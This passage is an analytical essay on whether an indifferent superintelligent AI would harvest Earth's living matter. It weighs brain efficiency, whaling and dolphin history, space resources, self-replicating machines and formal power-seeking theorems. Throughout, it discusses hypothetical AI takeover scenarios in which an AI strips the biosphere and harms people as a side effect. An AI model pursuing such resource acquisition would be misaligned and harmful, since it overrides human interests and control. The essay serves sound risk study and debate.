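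The chip may outperform the brain by weight. If a 1.4-kilogram brain does 10^15 operations per second, it does about 7 × 10^14 per kilogram. A Rubin does twice as many per kilogram with 4-bit numbers, if it and its share of the rack weigh 25 kilograms. The brain also needs a body to keep it alive, and a whole person uses about 100 watts and weighs perhaps 70 kilograms. Compared with a whole person, the chip does slightly more operations per joule and about 100 times as many per kilogram.

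### Are brains already close to the limit?

If evolution had left brains far from what physics allows, an AI might get much more thinking out of the same energy. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argued that there isn't much left to gain. He wrote that Landauer's minimum applies only to bits that are wrong half the time or take forever to switch, and that a fast, reliable bit needs about 50 times as much energy. He treated a wire as a row of devices, each about a nanometre long and using roughly this much energy whenever a bit passes. Given the amount of wiring in the brain, he estimated that signalling alone should take about a watt, and that multiplying signals at the synapses, at a precision of about 8 bits, should take another 0.1 to 1 watt. Since he put the brain's power at about 10 watts, he concluded that it was within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of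 its size.

In one reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a writer using the name DaemonicSigil argued that a machine can use a lot of energy to hold a bit reliably and then recover most of it when the bit is erased. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A computer also doesn't have to multiply the way the brain does. Cannell's figures imply about 6,000 electronvolts (a very small unit of energy) for an 8-bit multiplication, while a digital version could in principle use less than a third of one electronvolt. Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which erase bits as they go, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. He doubted that reversible computers would ever be practical at room temperature.

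The physicist Steven Byrnes disputed the wire model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A normal transistor needs about half a volt to switch reliably, but a wire can carry a readable signal at less than a thousandth of a volt. Chip designers use the higher voltage for both, so the wires lose roughly a million times more energy than necessary. Byrnes listed several possible fixes, such as a tiny voltage converter at every transistor. Some have worked in laboratories, but he did not expect any of them to reach commercial chips.

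Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been sympathetic to Cannell's ideas and had given a talk on them, offered a prize for checking them. His account of the results, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), includes a calculation that an ordinary coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules (million-billionths of a joule) per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's supposed minimum of about 10. Gietelink Oldenziel ended up "much more skeptical" of the theory, though he still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible. A coaxial cable is much too thick to fit inside a chip or a brain, so the example disproves the physical minimum but doesn't show that anyone can make thin wires that efficient.

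Two of the physicists Carlsmith consulted also doubted that brains are near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel calls this very unlikely. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along a fibre.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain even closer to the Landauer limit than Cannell did. It estimates that the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, 1.26 times the minimum. But that minimum comes from a model in which the brain does 6 × 10^18 operations per second and uses 128 bits for each. At Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second, the same formula gives a minimum of less than half a milliwatt, and the brain would be using nearly 8,000 times that.

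The critics seem to be right about the physics. Cannell has a better case for the narrower claim that nobody knows how to build a computer that does a brain's work on much less power. That is less reassuring here, because an AI able to take a forest apart molecule by molecule might also manage the engineering that Byrnes thinks is difficult.

A computer less efficient than a brain could still be the better choice if energy is easy to get. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, one reader pointed out that birds fly very efficiently, but an aeroplane burning cheap jet fuel can get to London faster.

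### Most living matter is not brain

All of this concerns brains, which are a tiny part of the biosphere. Most of the rest is wood. A human brain is about 2% of a person's weight, so human brains hold roughly two-millionths of the carbon in living things. Even if every animal had as large a brain for its size as people do, brains would hold less than 0.01% of that carbon.

Other cells also process information when they copy DNA and translate it into proteins, and Wolpert's research found that protein synthesis is very energy efficient. But a tree's cells don't help an AI prove a theorem. People can grow neurons and use them in computers, but nobody has a comparable use for tree trunks.

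A data centre is a better computer than either a forest or a cliff. For nearly all of the biosphere, an AI would be choosing between raw materials, and it would have reason to use the forest only if the forest were better than rock or seawater for making or running computers.

### What does computing run short of?

By dry weight, wood is about half carbon and about 6% hydrogen, and most of the rest is oxygen. Chips are mostly silicon, with copper wiring and small amounts of many other elements. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) found that the heat sink and circuit board account for nearly all the depletion of metals in making an AI graphics card, while the processor and memory account for most of the carbon emissions. This suggests that the computing parts use little scarce metal but a lot of energy and processing. Wood would supply almost none of the metal.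 Some of its carbon could go into plastic circuit boards, or into diamond-like computers if the AI learned to make them, but the sea, coal and limestone all hold more carbon than living things do. Oxygen is also plentiful in the Earth's crust, where it makes up nearly half the weight, and hydrogen is plentiful in seawater.

Manufacturing is a more likely bottleneck, and a larger supply of carbon would not speed it up. A Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA, and the hard part is putting the atoms in the right places. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Byrnes argued that the world would run out of AI chips long before it ran out of electricity for them. He estimated that a machine as capable as a person would cost less to run than his local minimum wage, even if it used 1,000 times a brain's power. Cannell agreed that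 chip production was by far the tightest limit at the time.

Demand for electricity has grown since then. Sharma reports that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and are projected to use 945 by 2030. But the 2024 figure was about 0.24% of the energy people used, and he concludes that even today's supply could support far more machine thinking than anyone uses. NVIDIA's engineers say that AI data centres work within tight limits on power and cooling, and that AI work depends on how fast chips can reach their memory and communicate with each other, as well as how fast they calculate.

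Burning the living things above ground in power stations would generate enough electricity to run the world's data centres at the 2024 rate for about 2,700 years. But an AI would need power stations to use that fuel, and it could also burn coal or gas in them.

Cooling would limit a much larger expansion. By Freitas's figures, an Earth 4°C warmer could shed an extra 10^16 watts. That is enough for 4 trillion Rubins, which at 25 kilograms each would weigh 100 billion tonnes, or a few billionths of the Earth's crust. Even an AI that tolerated much more warming would reach its cooling limit long before it ran out of rock. Burning the biosphere to power the chips would add to the heat.

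Reversible computers could change this. If its machines released almost no heat, an AI could run far more of them and might eventually run short of matter. It would then have reason to use everything it could reach, including living things, though they would add only about a five-billionth to what the rest of the planet could supply. Before that point, carbon, hydrogen and oxygen from living things would be useful mainly as fuel, when the AI had working chips and generators but not enough coal, gas or sunlight to run them.

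## Why do humans not hunt dolphins for their brains, and does the reason apply to an AI?

One reply to the conversion scenario compares an AI's position with humanity's own position towards dolphins. A bottlenose dolphin's brain weighs about 1.6 kilograms, a little more than a person's. People value intelligence and could catch dolphins in great numbers, but nobody hunts them for their brains. Set out as an argument, the comparison goes like this:

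1. Dolphins have large brains, and people value intelligence.
2. People have the boats and nets to catch as many dolphins as they like.
3. They leave the brains alone because their effort brings them more elsewhere.
4. A superintelligent AI would stand to living things, people included, much as people stand to dolphins.
5. So the AI would leave living things alone for the same reason.

The comparison uses "value" in two senses. People who value a dolphin's intelligence mostly admire it, which makes them less willing to kill the animal. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, lists growing awareness of whales' intelligence among the reasons governments agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. The AI in the scenario would value computing power as something to use, so the two cases would match only if people wanted dolphin brains as equipment.

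The factual part of the third premise is roughly right. Hunters in Japan and the Faroe Islands do kill small whales and dolphins (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, *Modern Whaling*, 1997), but they want the meat. The explanation is much less certain. People might leave dolphin brains alone because the tissue is useless to them, dolphins are hard to catch, something else works better, the law forbids it, or they like dolphins. An AI with far better technology and no affection for anything alive would share at most some of these reasons.

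### Six million dolphins that nobody wanted

Fishing crews in the eastern tropical Pacific killed millions of dolphins while catching tuna. Large yellowfin tuna there swim with schools of dolphins and stay with them even during a chase, so from about 1959 crews used speedboats to herd the dolphins and then closed a net up to two kilometres long around both animals. Many dolphins got tangled in the mesh and drowned. Deaths peaked at an estimated 550,000 in 1961, according to *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* (Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues, 2021). NOAA Fisheries, the US fisheries agency, puts the total for 1959 to 1976 at over 6 million in its *Frequent Questions*.

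These crews had already caught the dolphins, so keeping the brains would have taken only a knife and some room in the hold. The crews threw the bodies away, and according to NOAA Fisheries, canned tuna has never contained dolphin meat. Tuna could have filled the same space, but a valuable brain would have been worth giving up a few kilograms of tuna. Dolphin brains had no buyers, so opportunity cost explains very little of why the crews discarded them.

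Dolphin brains are useless as equipment because nobody can make one work outside a dolphin. A brain's abilities depend on working connections between living neurons, and these connections fail soon after death. The fat and protein that remain are easy to get from other sources.

People who want neurons for computing usually grow them. Cortical Labs, an Australian company, sells a small computer containing human neurons grown from stem cells, and the Swiss company FinalSpark rents out remote access to clumps of neurons grown in a similar way. When Cortical Labs' researchers trained neurons to play the video game Pong, some of the cells came from the brains of mouse embryos. But stem cells multiply in the laboratory, so a company that wanted more neurons could add incubators without using more animals.

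An AI that wanted neurons could do the same, so it would have little reason to collect brains. This part of the comparison holds up well for brains, but not for wood, which an AI might want as fuel. A tree can still be burned after it dies, while a dead dolphin's brain can't be used to think.

### Whales that were too fast to catch

Being hard to catch protected some whales for centuries, but that protection disappeared within a few decades. Blue, fin and sei whales were too fast and powerful for men in small boats with hand-thrown harpoons. Davis and colleagues describe a Scottish crew that got three harpoons into a large blue whale. The whale towed three boats and a 340-ton steamer for fourteen hours, and escaped when the steamer reversed its engines and the lines broke.

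In the 1860s the Norwegian Svend Foyn put a cannon on the bow of a small, fast steam vessel. The cannon fired an explosive harpoon on a heavy cable. Springs in the hold absorbed the whale's pull, and a steam winch kept the carcass from sinking. With this equipment, a crew of as few as six could kill the largest animals on Earth.

The whales also became more valuable. Early in the 20th century, manufacturers learned to turn liquid oils into solid fats by adding hydrogen, and they used whale oil in soap and margarine. From 1925, factory ships with a ramp at the stern could haul whales aboard and process them at sea, beyond the reach of British regulations on the Antarctic islands. The Antarctic catch rose from 10,488 whales in 1925 to 40,201 in 1931.

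In 1850, hunting blue whales wasn't worth the trouble, but that was a very poor guide to the next hundred years. Whether an animal is too hard to catch or has no known use depends on the hunter's technology as much as on the animal. A superintelligent AI's technology would presumably improve much faster than Foyn's did, and forests, unlike whales, can't flee.

Better technology would also improve the AI's alternatives, such as solar panels and extracting carbon from seawater, so it wouldn't necessarily make living things worth harvesting. But it does mean we can't assume that people's current reasons for leaving an animal alone would apply to an AI.

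### Do better substitutes end the use of animals?

Petroleum did not end the threat to whales, although it is a well-known example of a substitute that supposedly saved an animal. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps, and American whaling declined in the last decades of the 19th century. But *Whale oil*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reports that sperm whales faced extinction by the 1960s, more than 100 years after drillers found oil in Pennsylvania. Boston Magazine's *New Bedford Scientist* reports that industrial whalers killed as many sperm whales between 1900 and mid-1962 as whalers had killed in the 18th and 19th centuries combined.

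Petroleum had replaced whale oil for lighting, but sperm oil was still a good lubricant, and the oil of other whales was now used in margarine. Petroleum even helped whalers hunt, because they switched from steam to diesel engines. A substitute ends the use of an animal only if it is better for every profitable use. Silicon chips might make brains useless to an AI as computers, but they wouldn't lower the value of wood as fuel, and might raise it by increasing the demand for power.

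Whaling shows what can happen when a better source runs low. Whalers preferred blue whales, but as these became scarce they turned to fin whales, and then to the much smaller sei whales. The International Whaling Commission, which governments founded in 1946 to manage the hunt, set its quotas in "blue whale units", with six sei whales counting as one blue. Whalers therefore had a strong reason to ignore sei whales, but only while there were enough blue whales to hunt.

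A glut of oil protected whales for a single season. The 1930–31 catch produced more oil than the market could absorb, so Norway kept its fleet at home the following season, and the Antarctic catch fell from 40,201 whales to 9,572. By 1937–38 demand had recovered, and the fleets killed 46,039 whales, the most in any whaling season. Soap and margarine makers can use only a limited amount of whale oil. Bostrom's argument about resources suggests that an AI with an open-ended goal would seldom have all the energy it wanted, although an AI with enough solar power might still find the energy in a forest too small to be worth collecting.

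### The Navy's living dolphins

In a sense, the US Navy uses dolphin brains as equipment. It has trained dolphins since 1959, and they now search for mines and help guards detect unauthorised swimmers. *Marine Mammal Program*, from NIWC Pacific, the Navy centre that manages the work, describes the dolphins' natural sonar as the most sophisticated known to science. The dolphins can tell an air-gun pellet from a corn kernel at 50 feet, according to MIT Technology Review's *A brief history of the US Navy's dolphins* (2019). The Department of War says that protecting nuclear-armed submarines is a particularly important part of their job.

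According to an undated report in Government Technology, the Navy's dolphin and sea lion programme has 90 dolphins, 50 sea lions and a budget of $28 million a year, or about $200,000 for each animal. Veterinarians and trainers look after the animals closely. Air University's *Marine mammal program contributes to national security* reports that Navy dolphins live about twice as long as other dolphins. The Navy has good reason to keep a dolphin intact, because it wants what the brain does and the brain can do that only inside a healthy dolphin.

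This arrangement depends on the Navy having nothing better than dolphins. NIWC Pacific expects that underwater drones may someday do these jobs, but writes that "for now technology is no match for the animals." The Navy has chosen three companies to develop new technology against mines (Ceder, 2026, *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology*). If machines outperform the dolphins, the Navy will have no military reason to keep feeding them. The dolphins would probably still be safe, because their keepers are fond of them and the public would object if they were harmed. An indifferent AI would have neither reason to spare an animal or person it no longer needed.

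### Cows and horses

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares discusses a similar objection, that people don't kill all the cows. He argues that people keep cows partly because they can't yet rebuild a cow's matter into something more useful to them. Researchers are trying to grow meat without the animal, and he thinks the cow population might collapse once they succeed. He adds that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and argues that the horses that remain without an economic use are there because some people like having them around.

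*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that farmers still need hens to make eggs but have bred them to lay faster than hens did a thousand years ago. Factory farms keep them in very unpleasant conditions because that is cheap. Some chickens bred for meat now have breasts so large that they can't walk. Being useful has protected chickens as a species but has done little for individual birds. An AI that needed people for some purpose might likewise redesign and house them for efficiency rather than for their welfare.

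Soares is right that usefulness is poor protection, since it disappears as soon as something else does the job better. But his cow example depends on technology that doesn't exist. An AI would need to be able to turn a cow, or a person, into something it wanted more, using few enough resources to make the change worthwhile. The earlier figures on energy and replicating machines leave it uncertain how soon an AI could do that.

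The horse example needs no such technology, but it supports a different conclusion from the one about atoms. Cars made it pointless for most owners to keep paying for land, feed and stabling, so people bred fewer horses. Cars didn't have to make horse carcasses more valuable for this to happen. Wild dolphins can survive even if they are useless to people, because nobody has to pay to keep them.

Whether an AI would treat the biosphere more like a horse or a dolphin therefore depends on how much the AI would give up by leaving it alone. In this respect, living things would resemble horses whose owner no longer rides, because forests and farms occupy land and use sunlight that an expanding industry could use, and protecting people and animals from the industry's side effects might slow its growth.

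### Law and affection

Dolphin deaths in the tuna fishery have fallen by more than 99% from their early level, to about a thousand a year since 2000. Ballance and colleagues trace the first improvements to the fishermen's own interests, since getting dolphins out of a net takes time. Around 1959, a captain from San Diego tried running his ship backwards until the far edge of the net dipped below the surface and the dolphins spilled out over it. The method spread quickly, and by 1975 crews were releasing about 98% of the dolphins they caught.

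Dolphin deaths stayed high anyway because the fleet caught so many dolphins, and reducing deaths further took outside pressure. Public outcry helped bring about the US Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972. In 1987 an activist working undercover on a Panamanian ship filmed the killing, and American television showed the footage. In 1990 the largest US canners stopped buying tuna caught in nets set around dolphins. An international agreement then set a limit on dolphin deaths for each ship, and a ship that reached its limit had to stop setting nets around dolphins.

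An indifferent AI might share the captain's motive. If animals or people were in the way of its machines, it would move them unharmed whenever that took fewer resources than any other way to clear the site. It would not care about the remaining 2%, and nobody could boycott its products.

Laws also depend on someone to enforce them. Stricter US rules on dolphins in 1981 were one reason many owners registered their ships in other countries or fished elsewhere. The Soviet Union belonged to the International Whaling Commission but ignored its rules for decades. According to NOAA Fisheries' *First Estimate of Number of Whales Killed During Industrial Whaling 1900-1999* (2015), Soviet ships killed 762 North Pacific right whales and reported 11. In the scenario, nobody can stop the AI, so a law would restrain it only if obeying served its goals.

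Writers still disagree about whether the law saved the whales. In Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026), a campaigner says that the Commission's ban, in force since 1986, saved the great whales from extinction. Messinger and Trembath give more of the credit to substitutes for whale products in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*. Davis and colleagues attribute the decline in whaling partly to conservationists and partly to whales having become too scarce to be worth hunting. Scarcity must have mattered a good deal, since catches had been falling for about two decades before the ban.

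Only the shortage offers any protection against an indifferent AI, and it protects just the last members of a population, after hunters have taken the rest. For an AI using ordinary industry, the equivalent of the last blue whales might be the roots and deep microbes that take more energy to collect than they contain.

### The dolphin that disappeared anyway

People have very probably wiped out one species of dolphin, the baiji, which lived only in China's Yangtze River and nearby waters. *Two Strategies for Researching the Endangered Yangtze Finless Porpoises* reports that researchers estimated a population of about 400 around 1980, and that surveys in the late 1990s found no more than 13. An expedition in 2006 found none. According to the Natural History Museum's *The baiji*, no sighting has been verified since the last captive baiji died.

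People did not have to want the baiji's brain or meat to drive this Yangtze dolphin to extinction. Live Science's *Dolphin Species Goes Extinct Due to Humans* attributes the extinction to gill nets, rolling hooks and electric stunning, which fishermen were using to catch other animals. *River Dolphins Can Act as Population Trend Indicators in Degraded Freshwater Systems* adds collisions with ships and damage to the river itself. About a tenth of humanity lives in the Yangtze basin, and the harm to the baiji was a side effect of their fishing and industry.

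Barbara Taylor, a marine biologist, told Live Science that even out-of-control whaling had not caused any extinctions, and that accidental deaths are "much more insidious" because people see them less. Hunting did wipe out Steller's sea cow, a giant relative of the manatee, in the 18th century. But accidental deaths can outnumber deliberate ones. The tuna fishery killed six million dolphins, about twice the number of whales that industrial whalers killed in the 20th century, according to Hakai Magazine's *In Graphic Detail*.

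The baiji shows that dolphins aren't safe from people just because people don't harvest them. An industry doesn't always wipe out the species it harms, though. Most dolphin species still exist, and the Pacific dolphins survived even the worst years of the tuna fishery, although one population fell to 19% of its original size. But those dolphins live in an ocean where people occupy very little space. An AI that covered the land with machines and altered the climate would leave fewer places undisturbed.

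### How far the comparison goes

There are fairly good reasons to expect an AI to ignore brains. Brains are useful mainly while they are alive and working, and an AI that wanted neurons could grow them. There is also no evidence that a more capable species automatically harvests a less capable one for its intelligence.

The comparison is much less informative about the rest of the biosphere. People depend on living things for food and oxygen, so even those who care nothing for nature have some reason to limit the damage. An AI running on sunlight or nuclear power might not depend on them. People also have many competing wants, and few people try to use every available resource for a single purpose.

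A stronger version of the argument, which doesn't depend on dolphins' brains, is that sunlight and rock offer an AI so much more than forests do that its machines would always have something better to work on. Sei whales were protected in this way while blue whales were plentiful, but whalers turned to them when better targets ran out. The argument works only if the AI always has better uses for its machines, or if the forests are no longer worth collecting by the time it has machines to spare.

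## Does plenty of matter and energy elsewhere make the biosphere not worth taking?

Several scientists have predicted that AI would find better places to work than the Earth. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, Tipler (2015) pointed out that people can live only in a thin shell of air around one small planet, while machines could expand throughout the universe. He expected them to "leave the Earth, and never look back," much as early humans left the East African Rift Valley.

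The Rift Valley comparison counts against his argument. Most of humanity left the valley, but millions of people live there now, and Kenya gets much of its electricity from the steam beneath it. A machine that can copy itself could also move elsewhere and keep using the place it left.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has made a similar prediction for years. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) quotes him telling a conference that AIs will realise "most of the resources are not in our thin film of biosphere." In his talk *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said AIs would go into space to build more robots, more AIs and factories that copy themselves.

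In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, Bardi expects people and AIs to compete for land until the machines find better energy in space, after which they may leave most of the Earth to people. He compares the eventual boundary between them to a treeline. But trees can't grow beyond a treeline, whereas machines would still be able to work on Earth.

### What an AI could find elsewhere

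The objection is strongest with numbers. The table's masses come from NSSDC's *Planetary Fact Sheets*, which archive NASA data, and a University of Rochester table of the planets. The figure for the asteroid belt is a common estimate.

| Source of matter | Mass, kg | Multiple of the biosphere's dry mass |
|---|---|---|
| Biosphere, dry | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1 |
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10^21 | 2 million |
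| Mercury | 3.3 × 10^23 | 300 million |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10^24 | 5 billion |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10^27 | 1.7 trillion |
| Sun | 2.0 × 10^30 | 1,800 trillion |

Even if carbon made up only a thousandth of the asteroid belt's mass, the belt would hold more than 4,000 times as much carbon as living things do.

The Earth is also a poor base for a space industry. A rocket has to reach 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth, but only 4.3 to escape Mercury. The energy needed per kilogram is half the square of the speed, or about 63 megajoules from the Earth and 9 from Mercury. Sunlight on Mercury is nearly seven times as strong, and there are no clouds to block it. Machines on Earth also have to shed their heat without overheating the planet, while machines spread around the Sun could radiate heat from a far larger area.

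Gravity also makes the biosphere less useful as a source of energy in space. Burning dry wood releases about 19 MJ per kilogram, less than a third of the energy needed to lift that kilogram out of Earth's gravity, so shipping wood into space as fuel would waste energy. An AI could burn wood on the ground to power launches, but if it had moved all its work off the planet, it would have almost no use for the energy in a forest.

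On this view, any machine that an AI sent into a forest could have done far more elsewhere. The argument is weakest at the beginning, when the AI's factories, chips and power stations would all be on Earth. *We Colonize The Sun First*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, predicts that our descendants will first cluster around the Earth to be near the activity there, and only later will mostly want to be near the Sun.

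### Why not take both?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agrees that the Sun holds far more energy than the biosphere but denies that this protects anyone. He writes that the AI doesn't have to choose between them because "it can just harvest both," as long as the biosphere yields more energy than harvesting it uses.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already given this answer to Tipler, by name, in their 2016 paper. They allow that computers may be easier to cool in space and that solar panels may work better in the asteroid belt. But anyone who thinks an indifferent AI would leave the Earth alone, they argue, has to show that stripping the biosphere as well would cost more than it yielded. They find that hard to believe, given how readily people get a surplus from nature. (People get it from the convenient parts, such as crops, timber and fish. Nobody makes a living from microbes deep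 in the seabed.)

Soares's test ignores what else the machines could be doing. Suppose that harvesting a forest returns twice the energy it uses, but the same machines on Mercury would return twenty times the energy they use. The forest passes his test, but the machines would be better used on Mercury. An AI can harvest both only if it has machines to spare, so each side's case depends on what the AI is short of.

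### With a fixed number of machines

Suppose an AI has 1,000 mining machines and can't build any more. Each machine brings in a net 10 units of energy a year from a rich deposit, 4 from a poorer one, or 1 from a forest. The rich deposit holds 50,000 units, the poorer one 40,000 and the forest 2,000.

| Years | Where the machines work | Units brought in each year | What a machine would give up by working in the forest |
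|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Rich deposit | 10,000 | 10 units a year |
| 6 to 15 | Poorer deposit | 4,000 | 4 units a year |
| 16 and 17 | Forest | 1,000 | Nothing |

Tipler is right for the first fifteen years, because a machine in the forest would gain 1 unit instead of 4 or 10 elsewhere. Soares is right in year 16, when there is no more productive use for the machines.

An AI that goes to the forest early only delays its work on the deposits, which will still be there later. The AI ends up with 92,000 units whatever order it chooses. It starts with the rich deposit because it can use that energy sooner. An AI that didn't mind waiting would have no reason to prefer one order to another.

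If the rich deposit were a million times larger, the same machines would need 5 million years to empty it, and the forest would be safe all that time. Mercury alone has 300 million times the mass of the biosphere, so an AI with a fixed number of machines might never convert living things.

### When machines can build machines

An AI that could mine Mercury could probably build more machines there too. Suppose building a machine takes 5 units and the AI uses everything it mines to build more. Each machine at the rich deposit then mines enough to build two more every year, so the fleet triples annually. The AI empties the enlarged deposit in the fifteenth year instead of after 5 million years, and by then it has nearly 5 billion machines. Two thousand of them, fewer than one in two million, could clear the forest in a year.

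While the fleet is growing, though, the forest is better protected than before. A machine that spends the first year in the forest brings in 9 units less than it would have at the deposit. Those units would have built almost two machines, which would have multiplied to nearly 12,000 by the start of year 10. An AI growing this fast has a very strong reason to ignore the forest, but only until the growth stops.

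The argument that an AI would use Mercury instead of the biosphere assumes this kind of growth, in which machines build more machines. According to researchers quoted in IFLScience's *Humanity could make our own Dyson swarm but it would come at a great cost*, pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10^30 joules, about 90 million times the chemical energy in the biosphere. They propose turning the first material removed into solar collectors, which would power the removal of more, and the article cites an estimate of 174 years for the whole job. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue more generally that scale alone doesn't rule out a project for anyone with time, energy and equipment that can build more equipment. An AI could therefore use most of Mercury only if it can make machines that copy themselves, and in that case any shortage of machines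 would be temporary.

Even an AI with very big plans would probably have machines to spare. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching probes to colonise the entire reachable universe would take about six hours of the Sun's output, which an AI could capture with collectors all around the Sun. It would surely find other uses for energy afterwards, but it would then be short of energy or matter rather than machines, and it could use a few thousand idle ones to get more of both.

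Harvesting the forest might not be worthwhile even if the AI had idle machines. Suppose the AI has moved everything to Mercury, and designing harvesters and sending them back would take 3,000 units of energy. The forest would yield only 2,000, so collecting it would be a net loss however many machines were idle. The AI would also need a use for the energy on Earth. If it were short of matter instead, it might take the whole planet apart, but it would do so for the rock rather than the forest.

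An AI's attention is limited in much the same way as its machinery. A busy person may walk past a coin in the street because picking it up takes time and thought, but an AI that can run more copies of itself runs short of attention only when it runs short of computers. Tipler's prediction is therefore most plausible for an AI that has left the Earth completely. An AI that leaves factories running here would have the equipment and a use for the energy.

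### Fuel for the first months

Early on, an AI might burn living things because they are the nearest fuel. Suppose it starts with 10 gigawatts of solar panels, and its factories use all that electricity to make another 10 gigawatts of panels in six months. The factories could work twice as fast with twice the power, and nearby power stations could supply the extra 10 gigawatts by burning wood.

After six months, the AI has 20 gigawatts of panels if it ignores the wood and 30 if it burns it. Suppose it then stops burning wood, and its panels double every six months either way. Having burned the wood, it will always have 50% more panels than it otherwise would, and will reach every later size about three and a half months sooner.

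This would take about 25 million tonnes of dry wood, burned in power stations that turn a third of the heat into electricity. That is only about one part in 25,000 of the living matter above ground. To get the same boost in the next six months, the AI would have to burn more than twice as much wood and build more power stations when it could be making panels instead.

The wood adds nothing if the power stations already have enough coal, or if the factories are short of chips or robots rather than electricity. The AI also wouldn't need much fuel to get started in space. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as a reasonable upper limit for the mass of a machine that can copy itself from raw materials. In theory, lifting that much off the Earth takes the energy in about 1,700 tonnes of dry wood. Real rockets need far more energy than that, but far less than a continent's forests contain.

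Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaving the Earth alone would slow the AI down. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that the AI will start out on a planet with oceans to boil off as coolant and plenty of matter to turn into probes. That is a good reason to expect the AI to use seawater and rock for heavy industry on Earth, which could be deadly in itself, but it doesn't show that trees or people would be worth collecting.

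### What the formal model proves

The formal model in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paper handles scarcity more carefully than Soares's short reply. At each time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions of its universe and can hold some back, but it can't use the same resource in two regions at once. Its options in a region depend on the resources it has sent there, and each action may change the region, use up resources or produce new ones. Resources can include machines, techniques, or whatever the agent needs to travel through space.

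The theorems concern "cheap lunches", in which the agent gets back all the resources it puts in, plus something extra. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that one of the agent's best plans leaves unused. Then, by the first theorem, some equally good plan includes the lunch. This result is weak because it shows only that taking the lunch does the agent no harm.

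The stronger theorem applies when extra resources from the region would let the agent do better elsewhere. The proof compares plans that take nothing from the region with plans that use its resources. A plan that takes nothing scores at most the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without those resources, plus a constant for the region. Some plan that uses the resources scores higher in the other regions and adds the same constant, so a plan that takes nothing is never the best one.

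In the example with 1,000 machines, clearing the forest doesn't qualify as such a lunch until year 16, because no machine is idle before then. To that extent the model is consistent with both sides. But it can't represent an AI that always has something better to do. Everything in the model is finite, so the better sources eventually run out. Only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by leaving the forest until last. Tipler's objection fails in the model partly because these assumptions rule out the case in which it would succeed.

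The theorem also shows only that the agent takes something, which could be as little as one tree. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a similar point. He agrees that an AI with no concern for people would treat them badly, but says we already knew that. His example is that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He argues that the theorems don't establish the more alarming result, that an AI is likely to gain by taking enough to disempower humanity permanently. He also objects that the agent's level of concern for each region is set outside the model, so its designers could make it care a great deal about the region where people live. That is a fair criticism of the original paper as a general warning about AI, but it doesn't help people facing an AI that is already indifferent.

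Later formal work on whether AI agents will seek power has also had mixed results. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the idea but warns that it may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked. An AI deciding whether to burn a forest now or send its machines to Mercury could face this difficulty, since the better choice may depend on what it wants and how soon.

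Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other simplifications in their model. Real regions have no sharp borders, so smoke from a burning forest would drift into the next one. Their agent is also outside the universe it acts on and always finds the best plan. A real AI would have to approximate and might miss a way to gain more resources than it uses, though they expect a sufficiently powerful one to take that opportunity if it could work out how.

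### Bernard Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky answered the argument from plenty with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a tiny disc. If R is its radius and d its distance from the Sun, the share of sunlight it catches is

**πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6.4 million m)² ÷ (4 × (150 billion m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10**

or about one part in 2.2 billion. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky applied this share to Arnault's fortune of $170 billion and got $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but his being rich is no reason to expect that he will. He could spend it on a very expensive cookie if he wanted to, Yudkowsky wrote, but "if he wanted to" is doing almost all of the work.

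Yudkowsky also argued that the size of the solar system doesn't determine whether an AI would keep people alive. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could therefore do so even in a small solar system. If it didn't care about them, it would gain nothing by keeping them alive, however large the solar system was.

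The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same case with simpler examples. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house would be easy, but hardly anyone does it. Most people also don't give the nearest anthill the small amount of sugar that would keep every ant well fed.

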